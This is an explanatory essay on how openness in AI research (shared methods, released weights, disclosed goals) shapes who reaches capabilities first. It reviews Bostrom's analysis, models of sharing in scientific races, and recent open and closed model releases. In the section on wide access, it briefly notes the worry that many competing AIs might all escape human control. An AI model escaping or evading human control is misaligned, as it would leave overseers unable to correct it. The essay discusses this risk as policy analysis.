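# How Openness in AI Research Affects Who Gets Capabilities First: What Is Known and What Has Not Been Modelled

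## What does openness in AI development mean, and how could it change who is first?

Openness in AI development is the degree to which a developer shares its work with outsiders. Most developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They build large models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights, set by training on a great deal of data. A developer that finds a better way to train a model can publish the method or keep it secret. It can let anyone download the finished model, or run it only on its own servers and charge for access. Rivals build on whatever they can see, so these choices affect who reaches a new capability first and how far ahead that developer is, and therefore how long it can spend on safety work before a rival catches up.

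### What a developer can share

The word "open" came to AI from software, where its meaning is fairly exact. A program is mostly source code, so anyone with the code and a free licence can study, change and share the whole thing. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that models consist of weights as well as code, and that someone who has both but lacks the training data and documentation still cannot do everything that open-source software permits. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the weights and information about the data, but critics objected that it does not require the data itself. Paris and colleagues consider any yes-or-no definition too crude for AI. Academic and industry researchers took the same view in a framework published in 2026. According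 to *Openness as Antidote*, a summary from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, that framework treats data, code, weights, documentation and governance as components that can each be open to a different degree.

Who gets a capability first depends on how much a rival gains from each of these. Publishing science means describing methods and results, usually in a paper. A rival can learn from it how something works but still needs the chips and engineers to do it. Released code saves some of the engineering, and released data saves the work of collecting and cleaning it. Anyone who downloads the weights has the capability the same day, without paying for the training, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) for other purposes. But the weights don't come with instructions for making a better model. Roughly, weights bring a rival up to a certain level, while methods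 speed up its progress from then on. The distinction is blurry, because a good set of weights is also a good starting point for further research.

A developer can also share its safety techniques, meaning its methods for testing a model, monitoring it, or training it to refuse dangerous requests. This makes it easier for everyone to be cautious, although a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Separately, a developer can disclose its capabilities by telling outsiders what its models can do or how close a project is to succeeding. Rivals then learn what is possible and how far behind they are, though not the method, and they may speed up or give up as a result. Finally, a developer can disclose its goals, including what it plans to do with a powerful model and when it would hold one back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinctions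 in 2017, in the first full analysis of the subject.

Meta's Muse Spark shows that a developer can make these choices separately. When Meta introduced the model in April 2026, the public could use it in the Meta AI app and website, and selected partners could use it through a private preview of its API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Meta did not release the weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, noted the break with the company's earlier models, which had been open-weight. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said only that it hoped to open-source future versions.

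By August Meta had changed its policy. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). The same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed the company's goals in a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta released the promised weights on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. It also shared fast low-level code for running the model and tools for fine-tuning it, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) referred readers to detailed safety results and promised a full evaluation report. The model came under Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms. Meta offered no training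 data and no recipe for making such a model from scratch, so a rival can run and adapt Muse Spark Open but cannot repeat the work that produced it.

### Who is open at the end of 2026

Most releases follow this pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases that their developers present as open and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Some releases are complete. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) puts the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 in the same class. Lambert calls only models like these "open source" and uses "open weights" when anyone can download and run the trained model, whatever else the developer withholds. Nvidia's Nemotron models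 fall in between, since Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data.

The strongest models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI offer Claude and the GPT-6 family, respectively, only through APIs and their own products. Mozilla also classes Google's Gemini as closed in its comparisons. On September 1, 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, were closed, and the next four were open-weight or about to be.

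OpenAI offers both open and closed models. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the architecture in some detail but describes the training data in half a sentence, as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI disclosed more about safety. It fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and published the results. The larger model roughly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI was already offering through its API, so the release gave everyone access to a level of capability that paying customers already had. OpenAI itself described its open models as a complement to its hosted ones.

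Chinese developers supply most of the strong open-weight models. Lambert lists Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). A developer can announce a capability before releasing it, as Moonshot did with its latest large model. In late October 2026, the company published benchmark scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the scores in the meantime. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now offers the weights under the company's own licence. Moonshot described the training only in outline, but it chose to disclose one safety measure, which was that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro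 and says it cut its hacking skills*.

American companies have also begun to compete by releasing open-weight models. Meta has returned to open weights, and on December 1 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software work.

### Four outcomes that debates run together

The frontier of AI is the highest capability that any developer has reached. Outsiders see only the public frontier, which counts released models, and a developer may have something better in-house. People who argue about openness are often talking about different results, such as how fast the frontier moves, which developer gets there first, how large its lead is over the next developer, and how many developers are close behind. A critic who says openness speeds up AI and a supporter who says it stops any one company from pulling away may therefore both be right.

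An example with invented numbers shows how the four differ. Suppose a capability takes 120 units of research, and developer A produces 10 units a month, B produces 8 and C produces 6. If nobody shares, A needs 12 months, B needs 15 and C needs 20. If all three publish and each can use half of what the other two produce, A advances by 17 units a month (10 of its own plus half of the others' 14), B by 16 and C by 15. All three then finish in about 7 to 8 months, in the same order as before.

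| Who publishes | A finishes (months) | B finishes | C finishes | First | Lead over the next | Others within two months of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | A | 3.0 | 0 |
| All three | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | A | 0.4 | 2 |
| Only A | 12.0 | 9.2 | 10.9 | B | 1.7 | 1 |
| Only B and C | 7.1 | 10.9 | 12.0 | A | 3.9 | 0 |

Under full sharing, no developer overtakes another. If *r* is a developer's own output, *R* is the combined output of all developers, and *s* is the share of the others' work that it can use, then its speed is *r* + *s*(*R* − *r*), or (1 − *s*)*r* + *sR*. The second term is the same for everyone, so the first term gives the advantage to whoever does more research. That advantage shrinks as *s* grows, and when *s* reaches 1 they all finish together. A's lead falls from three months to about two weeks.

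The effect of more openness on who is first depends on who shares. If only A publishes, B overtakes A once B can use more than a fifth of A's work. If only the followers publish, the leader reaches the goal as early as it would under full sharing, and with a longer lead than under secrecy.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the three developers never duplicate each other's work. This may understate the value of sharing, since there is no wasted effort for it to prevent, but could also overstate that value, since every published result is new to the others. The example also gives everyone the same *s*, which is doubtful. Paris and colleagues point out that highly capable models take resources that only a few organisations have, so free access to code and knowledge does not by itself spread the capability. A developer with few chips may have a much lower *s* than a rich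 one.

A spillover is the gain B gets from A's work without paying for it. Diffusion is the process by which models, code, data and ideas spread from one developer to others, with or without the first developer's consent. A lead is how far the first developer is ahead of the next, and a lag is the time between one developer, or one class of models, reaching a capability and another reaching it. For instance, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026.

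A lead can also be measured in capability. When A finishes, B is 24 units short under secrecy and 7 units short under full sharing. But if everyone's research speeds up while the gap in units stays the same, the gap in months shrinks, and a cautious developer has less time before its rival catches up.

### Sharing as a game

The example so far fixes whether each developer shares or keeps silent. Real developers choose, and each one's best choice may depend on what the others do. Game theory is the standard tool for analysing such situations. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

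Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to publish their methods. Each gains 3 from reading the other's methods and loses 1 in advantage by publishing its own. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B publishes | B keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A keeps secret** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 1 if it keeps its methods secret, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to keep their methods secret and get nothing, although both would prefer the top-left corner, where both share.

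Small benefits from publishing can reverse this result. Publishing can attract researchers who want their work read, and outsiders may send back improvements. If those benefits are worth 2, publishing brings a net gain of 1 instead of a net loss of 1, and the only equilibrium is for both developers to publish. But these payoffs count only the developers' interests, and the public may rank the outcomes differently. For example, two developers could both be happy with publishing everything, even if it left less time for safety work than secrecy would.

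The players need not be alike either. Suppose A leads and still loses 1 by publishing, while B trails, has less to protect, and gains 1. In equilibrium, B publishes and A keeps its methods secret and reads B's. This closely resembles the situation in September 2026, when four closed models were at the top of the index and the open ones were just below. The resemblance is only weak evidence that developers reason this way, since a company might also release weights to win customers for its other products, or because its chief executive believes in openness.

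## What did the first full analysis of openness conclude?

OpenAI began in December 2015 with a promise to make its work available to everyone. Its founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, did not want a single company to control powerful AI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published that month, criticized the plan because it would help careless developers as well as careful ones. Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then analyzed the question more systematically in a technical report (Bostrom, 2016), and the journal *Global Policy* published the finished paper in 2017.

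Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that he knew of no academic work directly on the subject, though a little existed. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt had asked whether open or closed development is the safer way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They preferred openness, but called this an intuition and did not try to argue it rigorously. Goertzel also lists a 2008 conference paper on open-source AI by the researcher Bill Hibbard.

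Bostrom asks what would happen if AI research became a little more open than it was at the time, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their research at conferences and sometimes released the code. By openness he usually means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He judges its long-term effects by how it would affect two problems: the control problem, which is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls such AI to use it for the common good. He describes three ways openness could affect both problems and gives them very different weights.

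| Pathway | Control problem | Political problem | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | Probably worse, with less time to prepare | Unclear | Weak |
| Closer race | Worse, because the leader cannot afford to slow down | Mixed: monopoly is less likely, but so is global coordination | Heavy |
| Wider outside engagement | Better, because outsiders may help safety most | Probably better, because more people can plan ahead | Important, though some of it does not need open code |

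### Does openness speed up AI?

Making existing software free lets more people use it, so the immediate effect is easy to predict. Over a longer period, openness also changes the amount of research that companies fund. For this effect, Bostrom distinguishes between a rule requiring all developers to be open and one developer's choice to be open.

If a law or professional norm made every developer publish, companies would earn less from their ideas and might spend less on looking for new ones. But they would also duplicate less of each other's work and waste less effort on patents. They would still have some reasons to do research. Doing original work helps a company understand other people's work and gives it a head start while they copy. The company may also own something that its new idea makes more valuable, as a mining company profits from a new technique for reaching its own ore even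 if its competitors use the technique too. Talented researchers also prefer employers that let them publish. Bostrom cannot say whether such a rule would speed up progress or slow it down.

Bostrom is more confident about a single developer that publishes more than is good for its profits. Other companies can still keep their own secrets, so they retain most of their incentives, and everyone gets the published ideas. But he cites a 2003 growth model by Saint-Paul in which free innovations can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. He also assumes that the money the developer gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption, which is doubtful for a company that puts its revenue back into research.

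Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a lot if advanced AI arrived sooner and cured diseases. For future generations, the risk of a permanent catastrophe matters more. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open in any case, so extra openness would mostly speed up the rest of AI research and leave safety further behind. But if advanced AI arrived sooner, it might prevent a disaster from some other technology.

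Bostrom gives all this little weight because he expects a bit more openness to have only a modest effect on speed. That guess was more reasonable in 2016, when much of the field already published, than it is now. In the three-developer example above, going from complete secrecy to full publication cut the time to the goal from 12 months to about 7. Going from today's closed frontier to full publication might be closer to that change than to the small step he had in mind.

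### Why a closer race removes the option to pause

A developer's results depend on its algorithms, computing power and data. If everyone can use the same algorithms, or even the same code, the remaining differences between developers come mainly from computing power and data. Bostrom concludes that openness would therefore leave developers closer together, with more of them near the front.

The conclusion follows if the developer with the best algorithms also tends to have the most computing power, or if the two are unrelated. It can fail when one advantage makes up for another. Suppose A has ten times B's computing power, but B's algorithms get eight times as much out of each chip. A's overall lead is then a factor of 1.25. If both publish, A can use B's algorithms, and its lead grows to a factor of ten. Bostrom also describes a world in which everyone is open, but a leader gains ground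 if only its followers publish, as the earlier example showed. His distinction between one developer's choice and a general rule therefore matters for the race too, though he applies it only to the speed of progress.

His list of things a developer can share does not include trained weights. The computing power and data needed for training have already gone into the weights, so releasing weights can narrow gaps that releasing algorithms does not, at least up to the released model's level of capability.

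A longer lead gives a developer more time to make its system safe before rivals catch up. Suppose an AI system works, but its developer needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. The developer may not have been able to do this earlier, because the solution depends on the details of the finished system. With an eight-month lead it can do the work and still be first, but with a two-month lead it would lose first place to any rival that doesn't stop for the same work. Similarly, if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose the safe one and stay ahead.

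An earlier Slate Star Codex essay tells a version of this story. The careful Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and publishes the plans before testing is complete. The careless Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the machine on. The danger in the essay depends on AI improving very quickly and being hard to control, whereas Bostrom's version requires only that some of the work on controlling AI has to come last.

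If a rival won't wait, a developer with a lead of less than six months can't pause for six months of work without losing that lead. But openness removes the option to pause only if the lead would have been long enough without it. In the three-developer example, A was three months ahead under secrecy and less than two weeks ahead under full publication. Both leads were too short, so openness would not have changed whether A could pause. The 93-day lag that Raschka estimated for Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about half of six months, and another closed developer may be even closer to the leader.

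The argument also assumes that at least one rival within six months of the leader is careless enough to skip the same work. If all of them would stop to do it, the leader could stop too. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to include at least one such team. If each rival has a 10% chance of being careless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is careless is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. These figures only illustrate how fast the danger could grow with the number of developers, since nobody knows the real percentage and rivals may influence each other.

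The six-month figure is also invented, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think that a pause about that long could be useful. He supposes that once researchers can probe the real system, safety research advances rapidly for some weeks or months and then more slowly for about a year. The early burst is a plausible assumption. In many versions of his model, the best policy for people alive today is to pause for a few months or years before deploying. He also treats the length of the pause as something that company leaders or governments may be able to choose, but a company acting alone in a close race has much less choice.

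### Would openness help large developers or small ones?

Bostrom argues that openness could improve smaller groups' chances of winning. In closed development, each group has to find every important idea for itself, whereas in open development the groups share what they find and the winner may only have to add the last missing piece. He suggests that a group's chance of winning therefore grows faster than its size when development is closed, but roughly in proportion to its size when development is open.

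A footnote gives a small model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year, so someone working alone for *y* years finds it with probability *p* = 1 − *e*^(−*ry*). A group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − *e*^(−*rny*). If building the AI takes *k* ideas, the group's chance of success is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times that of the lone researcher. While even the group is unlikely to have found any given idea, *q* is about *n* times *p*, so the group is about *n*^*k* times as likely to succeed.

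Suppose a group of four and a group of one both need two ideas. The group of four is about four times as likely to have found each idea, so it is about 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely to have found both. If the groups share the first idea, they need only the second, and the larger group is about four times as likely to have found it.

The 16 is a ratio between two chances of having succeeded by some date, and it holds only early on. With more time the lone researcher catches up, because the larger group cannot find the same idea twice. In a race, what usually matters is who finishes first. If both groups continue until they succeed, the lone researcher has a 1 in 9 chance of finding both ideas first, averaged over all possible finishing times. When only the last idea is missing, that chance is 1 in 5.

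| Group of four compared with group of one | Closed: each must find two ideas | Open: one idea is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having succeeded, early on | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| The same, once the lone researcher has an even chance of each idea | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Chance of finishing first | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Openness still raises the small group's chance of winning the race from 11% to 20%, but this is a smaller gain than the comparison of 16 with 4 suggests. The model leaves out anything that makes large groups less efficient, such as two colleagues pursuing the same idea. It also assumes that both groups have all the computing power they need.

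The direction of the argument depends on that assumption. If the world already has more than enough computing power and lacks only one clever algorithm, openness gives outsiders a better chance. If computing power is scarce, published algorithms are most useful to whoever has the chips. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely, since money can buy computing power and governments can to some extent control it. Bostrom thought that a single company or small team was more likely to make a critical discovery than to control most of the world's computing power. He did not know whether algorithms or computing power would be the bottleneck, so he reached no conclusion about the overall effect.

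OpenAI (2024) gave some evidence for the hardware case when it publicly replied to Musk's lawsuit. Its leaders concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year, much more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The company was defending its decision to seek profits, so it had a motive to stress the cost. But if its leaders were right, a lone researcher who had every published idea but no chips would have far less than a 20% chance.

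### Does wide access guard against concentrated power?

Musk argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Altman expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as a mostly decent population restrains its criminals. Goertzel and Pitt argued that secrecy protects people less than it seems to, because someone may take over a secret project's leadership by force or subversion, or a member may defect with the work. They also observed that terrorists had made little use of dangerous technical knowledge that was already public, apparently because few of them had the engineering skills.

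Bostrom agrees that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI, and he counts that in favour of openness. But he doubts that a large number of AIs would keep each other under control. They might all escape human control, and competition among them might not protect us, just as competition among modern humans did not save other human species from extinction. Openness also encourages developers to use the same published code, so their AIs may share the same flaw. If a variety of AIs did make the world safer, a single developer could deliberately build several that balance each other, although it would have little private reason to give them different goals.

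Bostrom also worries about a world with many independent powers. Some future weapon, such as an engineered microbe, may be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. The more actors can make it, the more likely one of them is to release it. He therefore sees advantages in what he calls a singleton, a world order in which one agency makes the highest-level decisions and can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also represent many people, so preventing a monopoly and preventing a singleton are separate aims.

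Slate Star Codex was less worried about monopoly, expecting governments to break up a company that became too powerful. Bostrom, by contrast, finds a lower chance of monopoly attractive, but thinks a lower chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. The political effects of a closer race seem negative on balance to him when judged by the risk of a permanent catastrophe. He does not put numbers on any of this. In a note, he allows that someone who cares only about people alive today has better reasons to want a close race, because the resources at stake may be so large that getting some share matters far more to a person than getting a big one.

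His argument about ideas also implies an exception to his conclusion that openness makes capture by a small group less likely. If AI is one insight away from very fast improvement, openness raises the chance that a small group finds that insight and takes everything. So wide access to methods spreads power only if being first doesn't bring a decisive advantage.

### What would outsiders contribute?

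Openness gives outside experts the access they need to make a system safer, but also to make it more capable, so it is not obvious that openness helps safety more. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might. First, developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety, and a fresh view is worth more there. Second, everyone benefits from safety while a company profits from performance, so outsiders may put a larger share of their effort into safety than the company's staff do.

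Both reasons are plausible, but he has no measurements for either. He admits that volunteers might prefer to work on capabilities, which may be more fun and a better way to show skill. A group that cares unusually strongly about safety could also lose focus by letting less careful people in, although he warns that most groups will think they are unusually committed to safety.

A developer can get some of these benefits without publishing its algorithms. Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about goals, because a competitor that expects to gain from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. He is less sure about disclosing capabilities. Disclosure helps society prepare and makes it easier for a government to see when to nationalise a project, but in a race model he wrote with Stuart Armstrong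 and Carl Shulman, it can make the race more dangerous.

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a response to the first version of his paper, called for finer distinctions within the technical material. Krakovna considered papers and data more useful for research than code, and less dangerous because rebuilding a system from a paper is hard. She suggested publishing the code that specifies a system's objective, so that the public could check it, but not the code that pursues the objective. This would be harder with today's large models, whose behaviour depends on their weights rather than on a short statement of purpose.

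### Can a developer start open and close later?

Bostrom's main objection to open science and code applies to the end of the race. Ideas published many years earlier will probably have reached everyone by then anyway. A developer could therefore benefit from publishing while the stakes are low and stop when its lead begins to matter.

But openness was also supposed to reassure others that they would share in the results. If a developer can reverse its policy, its promise to share isn't credible, and rivals have as much reason to race as before. If the developer somehow makes the policy irreversible, the promise becomes credible, but the developer can no longer protect its lead when it needs time for control work. Bostrom adds that closed developers may find it easier to open up than open ones find it to close. In that case, a developer keeps more options by starting closed.

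OpenAI's founders were discussing such a switch within about a year of their promise. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Ilya Sutskever told Musk in a 2016 email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk replied, "Yup". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* reports that Sutskever also considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped recruitment. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so they are not a full record of what the founders thought, but they show that one founder regarded full openness as temporary although Altman had said publicly that everything would be available to everyone.

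Releasing weights only partly avoids the problem. A developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded, but it has no obligation to release the next one, as Meta's changes of course over Muse Spark showed.

A developer could instead promise a share of the proceeds and keep the technology closed. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments worldwide, including rival powers, buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Investors would then profit even if someone else's project came first, which might make them a little less willing to race. Established property law would protect their stake better than a company's stated publishing policy does. He does not expect this to make rival powers give up their own projects, and the scheme depends on the host government not seizing the company.

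### What would a formal model need?

Bostrom called his analysis preliminary. He gives the direction of effects and their rough importance, but not the numbers needed to build a model. Some of his steps follow from his assumptions alone, but others depend on how large an effect is.

| Step | Kind of claim | Quantities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness speeds up AI only modestly | Guess about size | Research output and spending with and without sharing |
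| Shared algorithms leave computing power and data as the main differences | Deduction, if all developers can use the algorithms equally well | How much of the others' work each developer can use |
| The race becomes closer | Deduction, if the advantages do not offset each other | Each developer's algorithms, computing power and data |
| A short lead rules out a pause | Deduction, if a rival will not wait | Length of the lead and of the control work |
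| Some rival will not wait | Guess about size | Number of rivals within reach, and the chance that each skips the work |
| Openness helps small groups | Deduction within the model of ideas | Number of missing ideas, and the computing power needed to use them |
| Outsiders help safety more than capabilities | Guess about size | How outsiders divide their effort, and how much time they save |
| A closer race does more political harm than good | Guess about size, and a value judgement | How much it lowers the chances of a monopoly and of a singleton, and how much each matters |

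A model has to include both a developer's lead and the time it needs for control work, because openness may shorten both. Suppose a developer has a lead of eight months and needs six months for control work, but publishing brings enough outside help to finish the work in four. The developer can still pause to do that work if publishing cuts its lead to five months, but not if it cuts the lead to three. Bostrom gives reasons to expect both numbers to fall, but no way to tell which would fall further.

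## Does sharing results change who wins, or only how soon someone wins?

Bostrom expected openness to improve a small group's chance of being first. But in a model from the philosophy of science, sharing can also make a discovery happen sooner without changing anyone's odds of making it first. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, tries to explain why competing research teams share what they know. Science credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, which sociologists call the priority rule, so a team that helps its rivals may lose the credit. Yet most scientists accept what the sociologist Robert Merton called the communist norm, that findings belong to everyone and should be shared. Strevens argues that even self-interested teams would sign a contract to share everything, and his argument relies on a result about races.

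### Sharing that leaves the odds unchanged

In the model, each team has a discovery density, which is a curve *f*(*t*) that gives its chance of making the discovery around each time *t*. The area under the whole curve is the chance that the team would ever succeed. This can be well below 100%, since some projects would fail however long they ran. A team's race-clinching probability is its chance of being first, given that both teams would eventually succeed. For teams F and G:

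C(F) = P(both would succeed, and F is first) / P(both would succeed)

Strevens considers three ways sharing could change the curves. The table applies each one to two teams that would finish after 6 and 9 months without sharing.

| Effect of sharing | New curve | Finishing times (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: each team is more likely to succeed at all | *j f*(*t*) | 6 and 9 | 3 |
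| Advancement: each team saves the same amount of time, here one month | *f*(*t* + *j*) | 5 and 8 | 3 |
| Compression: each team works faster by the same factor, here two | *j f*(*jt*) | 3 and 4.5 | 1.5 |

None of these affects the race-clinching probability. If sharing inflates F's curve by a factor *j* and G's by a factor *k*, both the top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by *jk*, which cancels even if *j* and *k* differ. Advancement and compression apply the same rule to both finishing times, so the earlier one stays earlier. For advancement, this requires that neither team could have finished within the time that advancement saves. Although the order stays the same, compression still halves the lead.

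The model also assumes that one team's success is independent of the other's. Strevens considers this harmless, because a link between them would change the top and bottom of the fraction by about the same amount. That is plausible if the teams would tend to fail together, for instance because the goal is impossible, but less plausible if the link affects when they finish. Two labs that use the same software may be delayed by the same faults and so finish close together. A small edge in speed would then decide the race more often than if their delays were independent. Sharing could therefore change the odds by making the labs more alike, possibly in the leader's favour.

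In a review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, the book that contains the chapter, Kasirzadeh objects that the model assumes sharing has no drawbacks and leaves out companies that restrict what the researchers they fund may say. Both omissions matter more for AI than for most academic fields because companies do most of the frontier work.

### An example with two labs

Suppose two labs have exponential discovery times, meaning that a lab still searching has the same chance of success every week. The leader has a rate of 2 discoveries a year, so it would need six months on average. The follower has a rate of 1 a year, so it would need twelve. Their combined rate is 3 a year, so the first discovery takes four months on average, and the leader makes it with probability 2/3. The last column of the table shows how much longer the losing lab would need on average if it kept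 searching without learning from the winner.

| Effect of sharing | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Leader's chance of being first | Months to first discovery | Months from first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 67% | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Both rates double | 4 | 2 | 67% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Both rates rise by 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Only the follower's rate rises, to 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
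| Each lab gains half of the other's original rate | 2.5 | 2 | 56% | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The leader's chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so doubling both rates makes someone win sooner without changing either side's chance. If the leader's rate is 2 and the follower's is 1, adding 1 to both increases the leader's rate by half but doubles the follower's, so the follower becomes more likely to win than before. Sharing changes each side's chance of winning only if it raises one side's rate by a larger proportion than the other's.

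If a leading AI developer publishes and its rivals don't, the closest match is the case in which only the follower gains, because the leader learns nothing new from its own paper. Exchanging results is fairer to the leader, but the follower may still gain more because the leader has more to share. The last row of the table uses the same rule as the earlier example with three developers. In that example, research took a fixed time and the leader always kept first place under full sharing. Here luck also matters, so the slower lab wins more often when the speed advantage is smaller.

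Labs could also design an exchange that leaves the odds of winning unchanged. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) describes a mechanism in which rival researchers pool their data and get back only part of the information, so that everyone gains and those with the most data stay ahead. In the two-lab example, if the leader's rate rises by 1 but the follower's by only 0.5, the leader's chance of winning returns to 2/3, and the first discovery comes about a week later than if both rates had risen by 1.

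With exponential times, past work doesn't count, so a lab that has searched for two years is no closer to success than on its first day. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops this assumption and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up. Letting past work count seems more realistic for AI, where developers build on their earlier models, and it means that the rates may change during a race. The general result about proportional sharing does not require exponential times.

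### Why teams might need a contract

If sharing leaves the odds of a live race unchanged, each team must benefit in some other way. In Strevens's model, the benefit comes from races that nobody would have won. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of ever succeeding and the follower 30%, and the leader is first in two thirds of the cases where both would succeed. Suppose also that a team that shares adds half of its own original chance to the other's. Sharing by the follower then raises the leader's chance of ever succeeding from 60% to 75%, and sharing by the leader raises the follower's from 30% to 60%. The table gives each team's overall chance of making the discovery first, with the leader's before the follower's.

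| | Follower shares | Follower keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader shares** | 60%, 30% | 48%, 36% |
| **Leader keeps quiet** | 67.5%, 15% | 54%, 18% |

Each team does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Yet both do better if both share than if neither does, because the chance that nobody makes the discovery falls from 28% to 10%. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the first section's example of two equally strong developers. Teams can escape it by binding themselves to share. Strevens recognises that other contracts might suit some teams better, such as one under which each gives the same amount of information. But somebody would have to decide what counts as the same amount, so he expects simple contracts to be more practical, and every team does better if all share everything than if none share anything.

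Two features of this example may not apply to AI. First, the leader gained because sharing reduced a real chance that it would fail. If both developers are certain to reach the next capability eventually, each one's chance of being first is just its chance of winning when both succeed. Proportional sharing doesn't change that chance and only helps the leader finish earlier, so a leader that expects to reach the capability anyway has little reason to agree to share. Second, sharing raised the leader's own chance of success by enough to offset the follower's gain. If sharing raised the leader's chance only from 60% to 66% while still raising the follower's to 60%, the leader's overall chance of being first would fall from 54% to about 53%, although it would still win two thirds of the races in which both succeed.

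### Can publishing early be the selfish choice?

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a description of ordinary science. Scientists can often claim credit for part of a discovery before anyone has completed the whole. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one. The paper got them credit for the theory, but it also encouraged other teams, which seems to be partly why they lost the race to build the device. Heesen asks when credit for a partial result is worth the help that publishing it gives competitors.

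In his intermediate-results game, several scientists work through the stages of a project in a fixed order. The time each stage takes is exponentially distributed, at a rate that can differ between scientists and stages. Whoever completes a stage can publish the result or hide it. Publishing earns credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished stages, but it also lets everyone else move on to the next stage. A scientist who hides a result works on the next stage alone for a while and hopes to claim credit for both together, but someone else may finish the hidden stage and publish it first.

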